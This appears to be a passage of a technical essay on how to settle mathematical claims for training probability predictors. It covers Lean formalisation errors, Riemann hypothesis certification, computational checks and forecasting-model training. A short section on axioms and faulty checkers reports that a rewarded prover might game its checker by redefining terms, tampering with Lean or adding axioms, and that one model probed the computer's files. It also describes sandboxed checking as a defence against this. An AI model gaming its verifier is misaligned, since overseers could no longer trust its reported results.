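
Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to train on this kind of search at very large scale. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A language model translated about one million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements. A central program sent these statements to many copies of the prover, which tried to prove or disprove them. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate variants and train on them before trying again.

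A trainer of predictors needs this two-sided search, but AlphaProof can tolerate translation errors that a predictor cannot. A badly translated problem is still a Lean problem that AlphaProof can practice on. If a predictor quotes a price for the original English claim, however, the same translation may give that claim the wrong label. Therefore, not all of the 80 million statements can be used to settle a predictor's bets.

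*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system built around Google's Gemini models. Gemini drafts a proof with gaps, and AlphaProof tries to fill each gap, returning a proof, a disproof or a failure. For each problem, AlphaProof used about 27.5 hours of computation on Google's specialised chips, at a cost of about 60 dollars. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars for each solved problem. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine. A simple loop of Gemini and the Lean compiler later solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest.

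The table compares this system with the general-purpose language models that Adamczewski tested. The sample of 100 is a random subset of the 492.

| System | Open claims attempted | Cost or limit | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 3,000 rounds of work per problem | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 OEIS conjectures | about $10 per settled conjecture | 9% |
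| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 OEIS conjectures | up to $50 each | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 OEIS conjectures | up to $50 each | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 OEIS conjectures | up to $50 each | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | sample of 100 | up to $200 each | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | sample of 100 | up to $200 each | 44% |

These figures date from May and August 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The conjectures are also easier than the word "open" suggests, because most have likely had little attention from mathematicians.

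The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost about 10 dollars each on average, but the trainer also has to pay for failed attempts. If each of the 345 conjectures that stayed open used its full 50-dollar budget, the whole run cost about 18,700 dollars, or 127 dollars per settled conjecture.

Provers settle a larger share of claims that people have already proved. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from that leading journal. By 2 October 2026, Axiom Math's prover had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40 of them, and the second-best entry, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced 34. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. Such claims are a good source of settlements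 but a poor test of a predictor that has probably read the published answers. Settled conjectures have the same weakness once their proofs enter later models' training data.

A nearly finished proof is weak evidence that a claim is true. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated failed proofs from AlphaProof Nexus and often found that the whole difficulty of the problem lay in one unproved step, which restated the target in slightly different words. Other drafts relied on "established" results that do not exist. A trainer who valued open bets by the fraction of steps proved would overvalue bets supported by drafts like these.

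### Formal statements that mean something else

The kernel can check that a proof establishes S, but not that S has the same meaning as the English claim. Small differences are easy to miss. For instance, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

Readers found such faults in the OEIS conjectures within hours of their announcement on a mailing list. One conjecture was that a certain sequence is defined for every positive n. Its Lean version included n = 0, and a model used that value to refute it. Another translation confused two sequences. Both refutations cost about a dollar or less. Adamczewski (2026) advised scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than 5 dollars in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*.

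A low settlement cost is a useful warning sign, but a poor rule for discarding verdicts. GPT-5.5 spent only 6 dollars on average per settled conjecture, so discarding settlements that cost less than 5 dollars would probably remove many correct ones along with the faulty ones, and would leave a sample of harder claims.

Measured error rates vary a good deal. For the *Annals* set, experts wrote the 50 statements by hand and reviewed them, and language models then audited the result. The audit turned up mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases the Lean version was faithful, but the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it is false. The experts corrected the mistakes before releasing the set, and nobody has found another since. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections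 by October. (This is not quite an error rate, because a statement can need more than one correction.)

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 machine-translated statements faithful, or about 80%. This was slightly too generous, because one approved statement assumed that a series has a sum in Lean's sense, which for real numbers requires the series to converge absolutely. The original theorem had no such condition, so the Lean version was weaker. A prover might prove a weaker version of a claim even when the claim itself is false.

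The most worrying result for a betting market comes from *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a program that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the program's treatment unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases the program had repaired the mistake. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix, the dimensions might not match and Lean would reject the statement. The program would then revise the statement until Lean accepted it, which would also correct the student's mistake.

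If the same thing happens when a program translates conjectures, the translation will turn false claims into true ones, and they will settle as true. An error rate measured only on known theorems would miss most of these errors, so a trainer should also measure it on claims known to be false.

Some collections are much cleaner. A human expert who audited the textbook statements in *M2F* (2026) found none that needed editing. Textbook theorems may be easier to translate because the author has usually stated every condition. *M2F* also warns that a language model reviewing statements in the expert's place may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them.

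Tests of automated review support this caution. Review by a model is better than no review, but it misses many errors. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked a benchmark of 300 translations and changed 56 labels from faithful to unfaithful and none from unfaithful to faithful. Its structured audit caught 29 of the 56. In *Sage* (2026), an automated judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71% of 45 translations, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

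Other checks don't need a judge. Tsoukalas and colleagues required the prover to verify the first few terms of each OEIS sequence before attempting the conjecture. This can expose a wrong definition of the sequence, though it would not catch a conjecture that wrongly includes n = 0. The search for a proof can also reveal an ambiguity. Two Erdős problems asked about the "density" of a set, which has several technical meanings. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs under a meaning that wasn't intended, so a bet on the original wording would have settled the wrong question. After the wording was corrected, the system solved the intended versions too.

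### Axioms, shortcuts and faulty checkers

Lean allows an unfinished proof to compile if the author writes "sorry" in place of the missing part. A proof without "sorry" can still fail to establish the intended claim, because its definitions may be wrong. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a Lean formalisation, free of "sorry", of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A reader, Michael Rothgang, pointed in reply to lines that a comment in the code described as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, the central object of the hypothesis. A placeholder written as an ordinary definition does not appear in Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses either, so someone has to read the definitions as well as that list.

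A prover rewarded for settling claims may also learn to fool the checker. It could, for example, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, tamper with its copy of Lean, or add a convenient axiom. *h1* provides some basis for this concern, reporting that its model tried to explore the computer's files through Lean.

Adamczewski's evaluation guards against such attacks by using three isolated environments. The model writes its proof in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiles it in the second, and the checker examines the compiled proof in the third. The checker requires the proof to keep the original statement and definitions and use only the three standard axioms. The axiom limit also rules out a Lean command that runs a calculation as compiled code, because the command relies on the compiler as well as the kernel and adds its own axiom.

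The kernel may have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Running a second checker takes little compute compared with the proof search, and it should be standard for any claim whose settlement will affect the predictor's weights.

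### Settling on informal proofs

A trainer might also want to count informal proofs because they are more plentiful than formal ones, but their error rate can be very high. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind study in which graders found only 13 of 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems (6.5%) to be "meaningfully correct".

Paying out bets as soon as a proof is published would be quick but risky. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once in October 2026, an event mathematicians call "The Drop". A market with this rule would have settled hundreds of claims together, whether or not each proof was correct.

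If an informal proof turns out to be wrong, its claim should return to open rather than settle as false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), mathematicians asked Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to formalise a proof drafted by ChatGPT. After the Lean proof was complete, they noticed a gap in the draft, which Aristotle had fixed by replacing the faulty construction with one that worked.

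### What settlement errors do to prices

Suppose a share e of true claims settle as false, and a share d of false claims settle as true. If a claim is true with probability q, it settles as true with probability

s = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)d

The Brier score rewards a predictor for quoting the probability that a claim will settle as true, so the best price is s rather than q. With e = 0.01, the best price for a claim that is certainly true is 0.99. The incentive to quote 0.99 instead of 1 is weak, because the expected penalty is 0.0099 at a price of 0.99 and 0.0100 at a price of 1.

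Larger errors on false claims matter more. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.10, a claim that is certainly false should have a price of 0.10, and an even bet should have a price of 0.545. A trainer who knows both rates can recover the probability of truth from

q = (s − d)/(1 − e − d)

This correction assumes that the errors strike at random, whereas in practice anyone who reads the Lean statements can spot some of them.

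Suppose 1,000 claims that everyone knows to be true are each priced at 0.99, but 10 of them have faulty Lean statements and will settle as false. A trader that can recognise the faulty ones sells a share in each and makes 9.90. It also buys a share in each of the other 990 and makes another 9.90, for a total profit of 19.80. The trader can do this without mathematical knowledge, for example by noticing that the English claim concerns positive numbers while the Lean statement allows zero.

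If the predictor also reads the Lean statements, it can learn to lower the prices of the faulty ones. Its prices will then be good estimates of what the checker will accept, but not of whether the English claims are true. A predictor that sees only the English cannot tell which statements are faulty and will keep losing money on them, so the trader's profit is a poor measure of how well the predictor understands mathematics. However, a trainer could have a person reread any statement on which the trader bets heavily against a confident price.

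Errors can also make the record contradict itself. Suppose one translator reads a conjecture as covering all n ≥ 0, and another reads it as covering all n ≥ 1. A prover refutes the first version with n = 0 and proves the second. Both Lean proofs are correct, but if the trainer files both verdicts under the same English claim X, the record contains both X and not-X.

If both X and not-X are recorded, no plausible worlds remain, because a plausible world has to make every recorded sentence true. The guaranteed profit g in the training loop is then the minimum over an empty set W, so a program may return an error or infinity. In logical induction, a trader exploits a market only if its net worths in plausible worlds have no upper limit. From the day of the contradiction, there are no plausible worlds in which to value the trader's shares, and its net worth was bounded on each of the finitely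 many earlier days. No trader can therefore exploit any market, and even absurd prices satisfy the criterion.

Contradictions spread further if provers may use earlier settlements as lemmas, because anything can be proved from X and not-X together. Forming the negation directly from S prevents contradictions caused by translating the claim and its negation separately. But related claims can also conflict, for example if "A and B" settles as true and A as false. The trainer should therefore compare each new verdict with those on related claims and, if they conflict, reopen the whole group until someone has found the error.

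### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that it equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 175,187 files, but no conventional paper.

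The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Mathlib already contained a definition called "RiemannHypothesis", and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This showed that neither he nor Claude had proved an easier statement under the same name. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

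Several checkers then examined the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They worked from an exported file that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the Lean source could interfere. In a further check, five of the files at first exceeded a limit on computation, and passed after Sutherland raised it. A trainer with a strict limit would have recorded the Riemann Hypothesis as open.

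The communities announced their verdict before all the checks had finished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that on 22 November Lean's standard kernel was still checking the full export. A contract that required this check would have settled later than one that accepted the communities' statement.

The certification covers only the formal statements. These include a generalised version of the hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but contracts on wider families would remain open. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team shortened the proof considerably, to about 76,000 lines.

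Few claims in a training batch would get this much attention. Here, Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, and dozens of people compiled the files themselves within two days. A typical OEIS conjecture has a machine-written statement that perhaps nobody has read closely. This certification is good evidence that checking can be fast, but it doesn't show that routine settlements will be as reliable.

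The Clay Mathematics Institute has a much slower rule for awarding its million-dollar prize for a solution. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account as of December 2026. Under the present rules, the institute therefore cannot award the prize before December 2028. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

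The delay would give a trainer little extra certainty about the hypothesis, since it would guard mainly against a flaw in Mathlib's definition or a fault common to all the checkers. The institute also has to consider who deserves the money, which has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true. A share in "Lean accepts a proof by the end of 2026" has already paid 1, while a share in "the Clay Institute awards the prize by the end of 2027" is worth almost nothing.

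Alessandro Masullo presented a second proof, written without AI, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*. He had reportedly worked on the problem for nearly twelve years. His argument runs to some 900 pages, he calls it incomplete himself, and mathematicians are still working through it. A bet on whether it is correct is still open, even though the hypothesis itself has settled.

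## Settling claims by running a computation

The trainer can settle many claims without a prover by running a computation. If a claim is about the output of a program that is certain to stop, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", the trainer can run the program and check. If a claim covers a bounded range of cases, the trainer can search that range. The trainer can often estimate in advance how much computation this will take.

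Claims without a bound are harder to settle this way. Running a program can settle "this program halts" as true, but usually not as false. Similarly, a search could find an odd perfect number, but checking numbers one by one could not show that none exists.

### What a timeout shows

If a program is still running after a billion steps, the claim "the program halts within a billion steps" is false, but the claim "the program halts" is still unsettled. *CWM* (2025), which describes a language model trained on records of running programs, notes that no finite run can show that a program never stops.

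A timeout can settle whether a program halts if someone has proved a limit on how long it can run before halting. For example, the Busy Beaver number BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a five-state Turing machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* explains that such a critical time exists for programs of every length. However, no program can compute all of these times, because such a program could solve the halting problem.

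Without a known limit, a timeout is only evidence that the program will never stop. The same paper argues that the longer a typical program of a given length has run, the less likely it is ever to stop. But if the trainer has written a loop that repeats a trillion times, a timeout after a billion steps is no evidence of whether it will stop.

Logical inductors price the dated and undated claims differently. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of never-halting programs that a fast algorithm can list. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n increases. But the price of the undated claim "M halts", about the 230-state machine from earlier, stays above 0 even in the limit.

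A proof can show that a program runs forever, which a timeout can't. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs, about a third of which can run forever on some input. For each of these, the model had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow endlessly. A checker can confirm a valid witness in under a second. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified nearly all the programs correctly, but it gave a valid witness for only 41% of its correct non-termination verdicts. If a trainer relied on GPT-5 for witnesses, claims about most of the non-terminating programs would stay unsettled.

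### Checks with a known error

The Miller–Rabin test is a fast way to check whether a large odd number n is prime, with a small chance of error. We write n − 1 as 2ˢ·d, with d odd, and choose a random base a. We then compute the remainder of aᵈ on division by n and square it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite.

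A composite number can pass for at most a quarter of the possible bases. With k independent random bases, it passes every round with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For ten rounds, this bound is just under one in a million.

The bases have to be random, and the trainer should choose them after the bets are in. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 passes with base 2, although it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A trader who knew that the trainer always used base 2 could look for composite numbers that pass with that base and bet that they would settle as prime.

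The error bound limits the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a passing number is composite also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers of about 1,024 binary digits, roughly one in 355 is prime, so there are 354 composites for every prime. After ten rounds, the bound allows an average of 354/4¹⁰, or about 0.0003, of those composites to pass, so the chance that a passing number is composite could be as high as one in 3,000. In practice it is far lower, because a typical large composite passes with very few bases. After 20 rounds, the limit is about three in ten billion, far below the error rates for translating claims into Lean.

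### Checks with a certificate

Some computations produce a certificate, which lets someone else confirm the answer without trusting the program that found it. For example, the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are a certificate that the number is composite, and anyone can check them with one multiplication.

Interval arithmetic does something similar for calculations with decimals. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds outward, so the true value stays between them. For example, one could claim that e^(π√163) is a whole number. The number is less than a trillionth below 262,537,412,640,768,744, so an ordinary calculation would probably make it look whole. With 25 digits of precision, the interval contains that whole number and the claim stays open. With 40 digits, the interval lies strictly between two whole numbers, which settles the claim as false. If the number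 were whole, this method could not prove it at any precision.

A satisfiability solver searches for a way to set variables to true or false that meets every condition on a list, as in 3-SAT. If it finds one, that assignment is the certificate. If none exists, many solvers can output a proof of this, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule and the last line is a contradiction.

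In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to find when the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². They showed that this is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. The proof of impossibility was about 200 terabytes. Checking such a proof can take as long as finding it, so a certificate doesn't always make a claim quick to settle. Someone also has to confirm that the list of conditions expresses the original claim.

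### Numerical evidence

A long run of successful checks provides neither a certificate nor an error bound. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every n from 2 onward, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. A trainer who settled the claim as true after 900 million successful checks would have been wrong.

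The Mertens conjecture is a more extreme case. Among the whole numbers up to x with no repeated prime factor, let M(x) be the number with an even number of prime factors minus the number with an odd number. The conjecture is that M(x) always stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. In *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, Hurst (2016) computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶. After the first few dozen values, its size never exceeds 0.571√x in this range, well within the conjectured bound.

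Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. Kim and Nguyen's *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) shows that the first counterexample is at most about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with more than eight billion billion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) describes attempts to find its exact value as currently futile.

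The checks up to 10¹⁶ were weak evidence because M(x)/√x changes slowly. Number theorists expect its largest values to grow roughly as a power of log log log x, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁶ and only 3.8 at Kim and Nguyen's bound. Checks like Hurst's settle the bounded claim, but how much they should raise the price of the unbounded claim depends on how early a counterexample, if one exists, is likely to appear.

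### Betting on the digits of π

Suppose the claims have the form "digit n of π is a 7", with n drawn at random between one million and two million. The predictor is a small network that must answer immediately and cannot run code. It can't tell the claims apart, so it quotes the same price p for all of them. A separate program then settles every claim by computing the digits, plus a few extra to rule out rounding errors.

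About one digit in ten is a 7. If the predictor quotes 0.1, its expected Brier score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

A constant price p has an expected score of (p − 0.1)² + 0.09. A trader can profit from every constant price except 0.1.

| Price | Expected Brier score | Trader's best constant bet | Average profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | buy | 0.10 |
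| 0.05 | 0.0925 | buy | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.0900 | none | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.1000 | sell | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | sell | 0.40 |

For example, suppose the trader sells one share of each claim at a price of 0.20. It receives 0.20 per share and pays out 1 on a tenth of the claims, so its average profit is 0.10 per claim. Over 1,000 claims it expects to make 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. At a price of 0.11 it would expect to make only 10, so it might need several thousand claims to be reasonably sure of a profit.

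To exploit the market in the strict sense, the trader must also limit its losses. Suppose it starts with 1 dollar and always spends half its money on shares of "digit n is not a 7", which cost 0.80 dollars each, waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. It can never lose more than the original dollar. Its money grows by 12.5% when it wins and halves when it loses. If it wins nine of every ten bets, its money grows by about 3.7% per claim in the long run, or roughly 1,500-fold over 200 claims.

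Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a sequence of claims pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true claims tends to p in every infinite subsequence that a fast algorithm can select, even using the market's prices. They also allow weighted selections. For such a sequence, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to p. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference, much as above.

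*Logical Induction* uses the example of digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The nth digit would not work, because a trader can run for time polynomial in n on day n, which is long enough to compute the digit and bet on it. The theorem also assumes that no fast method predicts the chosen digits.

In training, this means the trader should be about as limited as the predictor. A trader that can compute the digits will buy one share of each true claim and sell one share of each false one. It earns 1 − p on the tenth of claims that are true and p on the rest, an average of 0.1 + 0.8p. This is lowest at p = 0, so a predictor trained only to reduce the trader's profit will quote 0 instead of 0.1. The trader's profit on each claim is |p − y|, which is not a strictly proper score. Adding the Brier term may not correct this. With Dragonevskiy's weights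 of 0.3 on profit and 0.5 on the Brier score, the best price for these claims is still 0.

### A test bed with an adjustable delay

Claims about digits of π settle quickly, but conjectures may take years. To study how delay affects a predictor, an experimenter needs claims whose settlement time can be set in advance, which repeated squaring provides. The experimenter chooses two large secret primes P and Q and multiplies them to get N. The computation starts with a number a, then t times squares the current number and takes the remainder on division by N.

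No known method that works without P and Q is much faster than doing the t squarings one after another. An ordinary processor can do very roughly a million squarings per second when N has 2,048 binary digits, so a claim with t = 10⁶ settles in about a second, one with t = 10⁹ in about 17 minutes, and one with t = 10¹¹ in a little over a day. Anyone who knows P and Q can get the answer almost immediately by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (P − 1)(Q − 1). Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed this construction in 1996 for messages that nobody can read until a certain time has passed.

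An experiment could work as follows.

1. The experimenter writes a program G that performs t squarings on a and takes the last two decimal digits of the result, u. G prints 1 if u is below a threshold, which is 70 when a is divisible by 3 and 20 otherwise.
2. The predictor sees the claim "G prints 1 on input a after t squarings", but not G's code. It quotes a price and the trader bets.
3. The settlement source does the squarings and announces the result when it finishes.
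4. The experimenter, who knows P and Q, scores the predictor on all the claims, including those that are still open.

If the results behave randomly, the right price is 0.7 when a is divisible by 3 and 0.2 otherwise. The predictor has to learn this from settled claims. The experimenter can train it on claims with t up to 10⁶ and immediately check how good its prices are at t = 10¹¹, which is impossible with real conjectures.

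Knowing the right price r also makes the measurement more precise, because the experimenter can average (p − r)² directly instead of relying on noisy outcomes. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to test language models. It simulates worlds that produce short documents, for example about a company that may default on its debts, and calculates the exact probability of each outcome. Here the documents omit some facts, so no amount of computation would remove the uncertainty.

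Besides the delay, the experimenter can vary how many claims depend on the same computation. If 1,000 claims depend on one slow computation, they all settle together and provide only one independent piece of evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an infinite version, with groups of 1, 10, 100 and more claims, where all the claims in a group depend on the same unpredictable digit. The right price is 0.5 throughout, but a reasoner that quotes it will look badly calibrated most of the time, because the latest group contains more claims than all the earlier ones combined. The experimenter can also give true claims a different t from false ones, to imitate selective settlement.

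If only the delay matters, preparing the answers in advance and releasing them on a schedule takes less computation than running the squarings. The squarings must actually be run if the experiment lets traders pay for computation to settle a claim early.

### Training models to predict program outputs

Several groups have trained language models to predict what a program will do, but not always with rewards for good probabilities. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) gives the model a reward of +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one. *ExecVerify* (2026) gives a reward of 1 or 0 for the final output and also rewards correct answers about intermediate steps. With rewards like these, a model that is 30% sure of its best guess should give the same answer as one that is 90% sure.

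*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers a general remedy. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the Brier score of q. If the answer is correct with probability p, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A trainer could apply this reward to program outputs unchanged.

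In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logs of 497,056 machine-learning programs to predict the text a program will print, starting with the type of error, if any. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely error type (or to no error). Training used the log score, which is also strictly proper and penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On 1,700 new programs from the same 17 tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training. Accuracy rose with confidence, which shows that the ordering is informative but not that the probabilities are calibrated.

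Timeouts were the hardest outcome to predict. When Ko and colleagues used the model to guide a search for better programs, they never ran a program that it predicted would time out. This saves computation, but in a training loop with the same rule, wrong timeout predictions would never be detected.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to betting on computations. Before each action, its coding agent predicts whether a test will pass and chooses whether to trust the prediction. A trusted prediction earns α if it is right and loses αq*/(1 − q*) if it is wrong. With q* = 0.8, a wrong prediction loses four times what a right one earns, as it would for someone buying shares at 80 cents. To maximize this reward, the agent only needs to judge whether its confidence exceeds a threshold, which is slightly below q* because abstaining carries a small penalty. A second part of the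 training uses the log score on the actual results, which rewards accurate probabilities. The share of correct predictions rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. If a test gives no clear result, the choice to trust or abstain is neither rewarded nor penalized, which amounts to cancelling the bet.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole probability distributions instead of single outcomes. They had a language model write scenarios, such as a series of sports matches, and turn each into a program that calculates how likely the possible answers are. The training also improved calibration on other benchmarks. The uncertainty in these scenarios again comes from missing facts, but the squaring test bed could supply similar labels for uncertainty due to limited computation,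 since the experimenter knows the right price of every claim.

### How open mathematics differs

The digits of π have an obvious reference class. One digit in ten is a 7, and a predictor can learn this by counting. For a new conjecture, it is much less clear which earlier conjectures are similar enough to compare it with. Mathematicians also tend to state conjectures that have passed some checks and that they have reason to believe, so the share that turn out true depends on who proposed them and why.

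Evidence also arrives differently for these computations than for conjectures. Halfway through a billion squarings, no one knows how to tell whether the final result will make the claim true, so the right price stays at 0.2 or 0.7 until the computation finishes, and then jumps to 0 or 1. A conjecture may gain support when a special case is proved or lose it when a related conjecture fails, and a good predictor should adjust its price each time. Conjectures also often imply one another, whereas separate runs of G have no useful logical connection. A predictor could therefore do perfectly on the test bed without learning to use partial results.

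Every claim in the test bed also settles at a known time. Nobody knows how much work it would take to settle the conjectures that the models in Adamczewski's experiment left open. Some may be independent of the axioms, which can't happen with a claim about the result of a computation that is sure to finish.

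## Using forecasting questions that resolve later

A later event can also settle a claim. On 10 February nobody knows whether the highest temperature in London on 16 February will be between 37 and 38°F, but anyone can look it up on the 17th. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with real money, lists many such questions, and several groups have used them to train language models.

### Where the likeness to logical claims ends

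A forecasting question works much like an unproved mathematical claim, because the predictor quotes a price now and a public answer settles the bet later. Questions can also be logically related. If a set of temperature bands covers every possibility without overlap, their prices should sum to 1. "It happens by June" implies "it happens by December", so the first should never have a higher price than the second. As with logical claims, a trader can profit before any outcome is known if prices break these rules.

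A program can compute a digit of π, but nobody can settle the London question on 10 February by computing for longer, although a better weather model would help. There is therefore no proof budget to set, and the right price may stay near 0.3 until the day itself, whereas a reasoner with unlimited time would quote 1 for any provable claim.

A predictor can learn from forecasting questions how to weigh evidence and how confident to be, but not how to tell when further reasoning would settle a claim. The studies below measure forecasts of events, so they don't show whether what the models learned would carry over to conjectures.

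### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting for answers is slow, so most groups train on past questions and show the model only what was known at the time.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability p. Its reward for outcome y was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)². The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes. A larger run added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

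A proper scoring rule did not by itself produce honest probabilities. One training method the researchers tried, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several forecasts for each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the two forecasts in the group are 0.9 and 1. On average, 0.9 gets the better reward, −0.09 against −0.10. But the division turns the better reward into +1 and the worse one into −1, however small the gap between them. The forecast of 1 gets the better reward whenever the event happens, so it averages +0.8 after the division, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

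With this method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. Some answers then drifted into gibberish, which the group reduced by adding penalties.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions. They froze a collection of news articles at a given date and generated questions about later events from those articles alone. A second language model, which stayed fixed during training and could read later news, determined the outcomes. They discarded any question that this second model could not resolve with high confidence. The reward was the log score.

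The table gives the results on later questions that the models had not seen in training. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the events happen. For example, if events assigned a probability of 0.8 happen 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.2. Metaculus is a forecasting website.

| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
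|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model, trained (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 32B model, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | 32B model, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | 235B model, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 generated from news | 32B model, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
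| | 32B model, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | 235B model, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, the untrained 32B model did barely better than a constant answer of 0.5. Much of its improvement with training may come from better calibration rather than from knowing more about the events. Correcting the average gap between forecasts and outcomes within each group of forecasts lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the calibration error. That square is 0.047 here, and the total improvement was 0.068.

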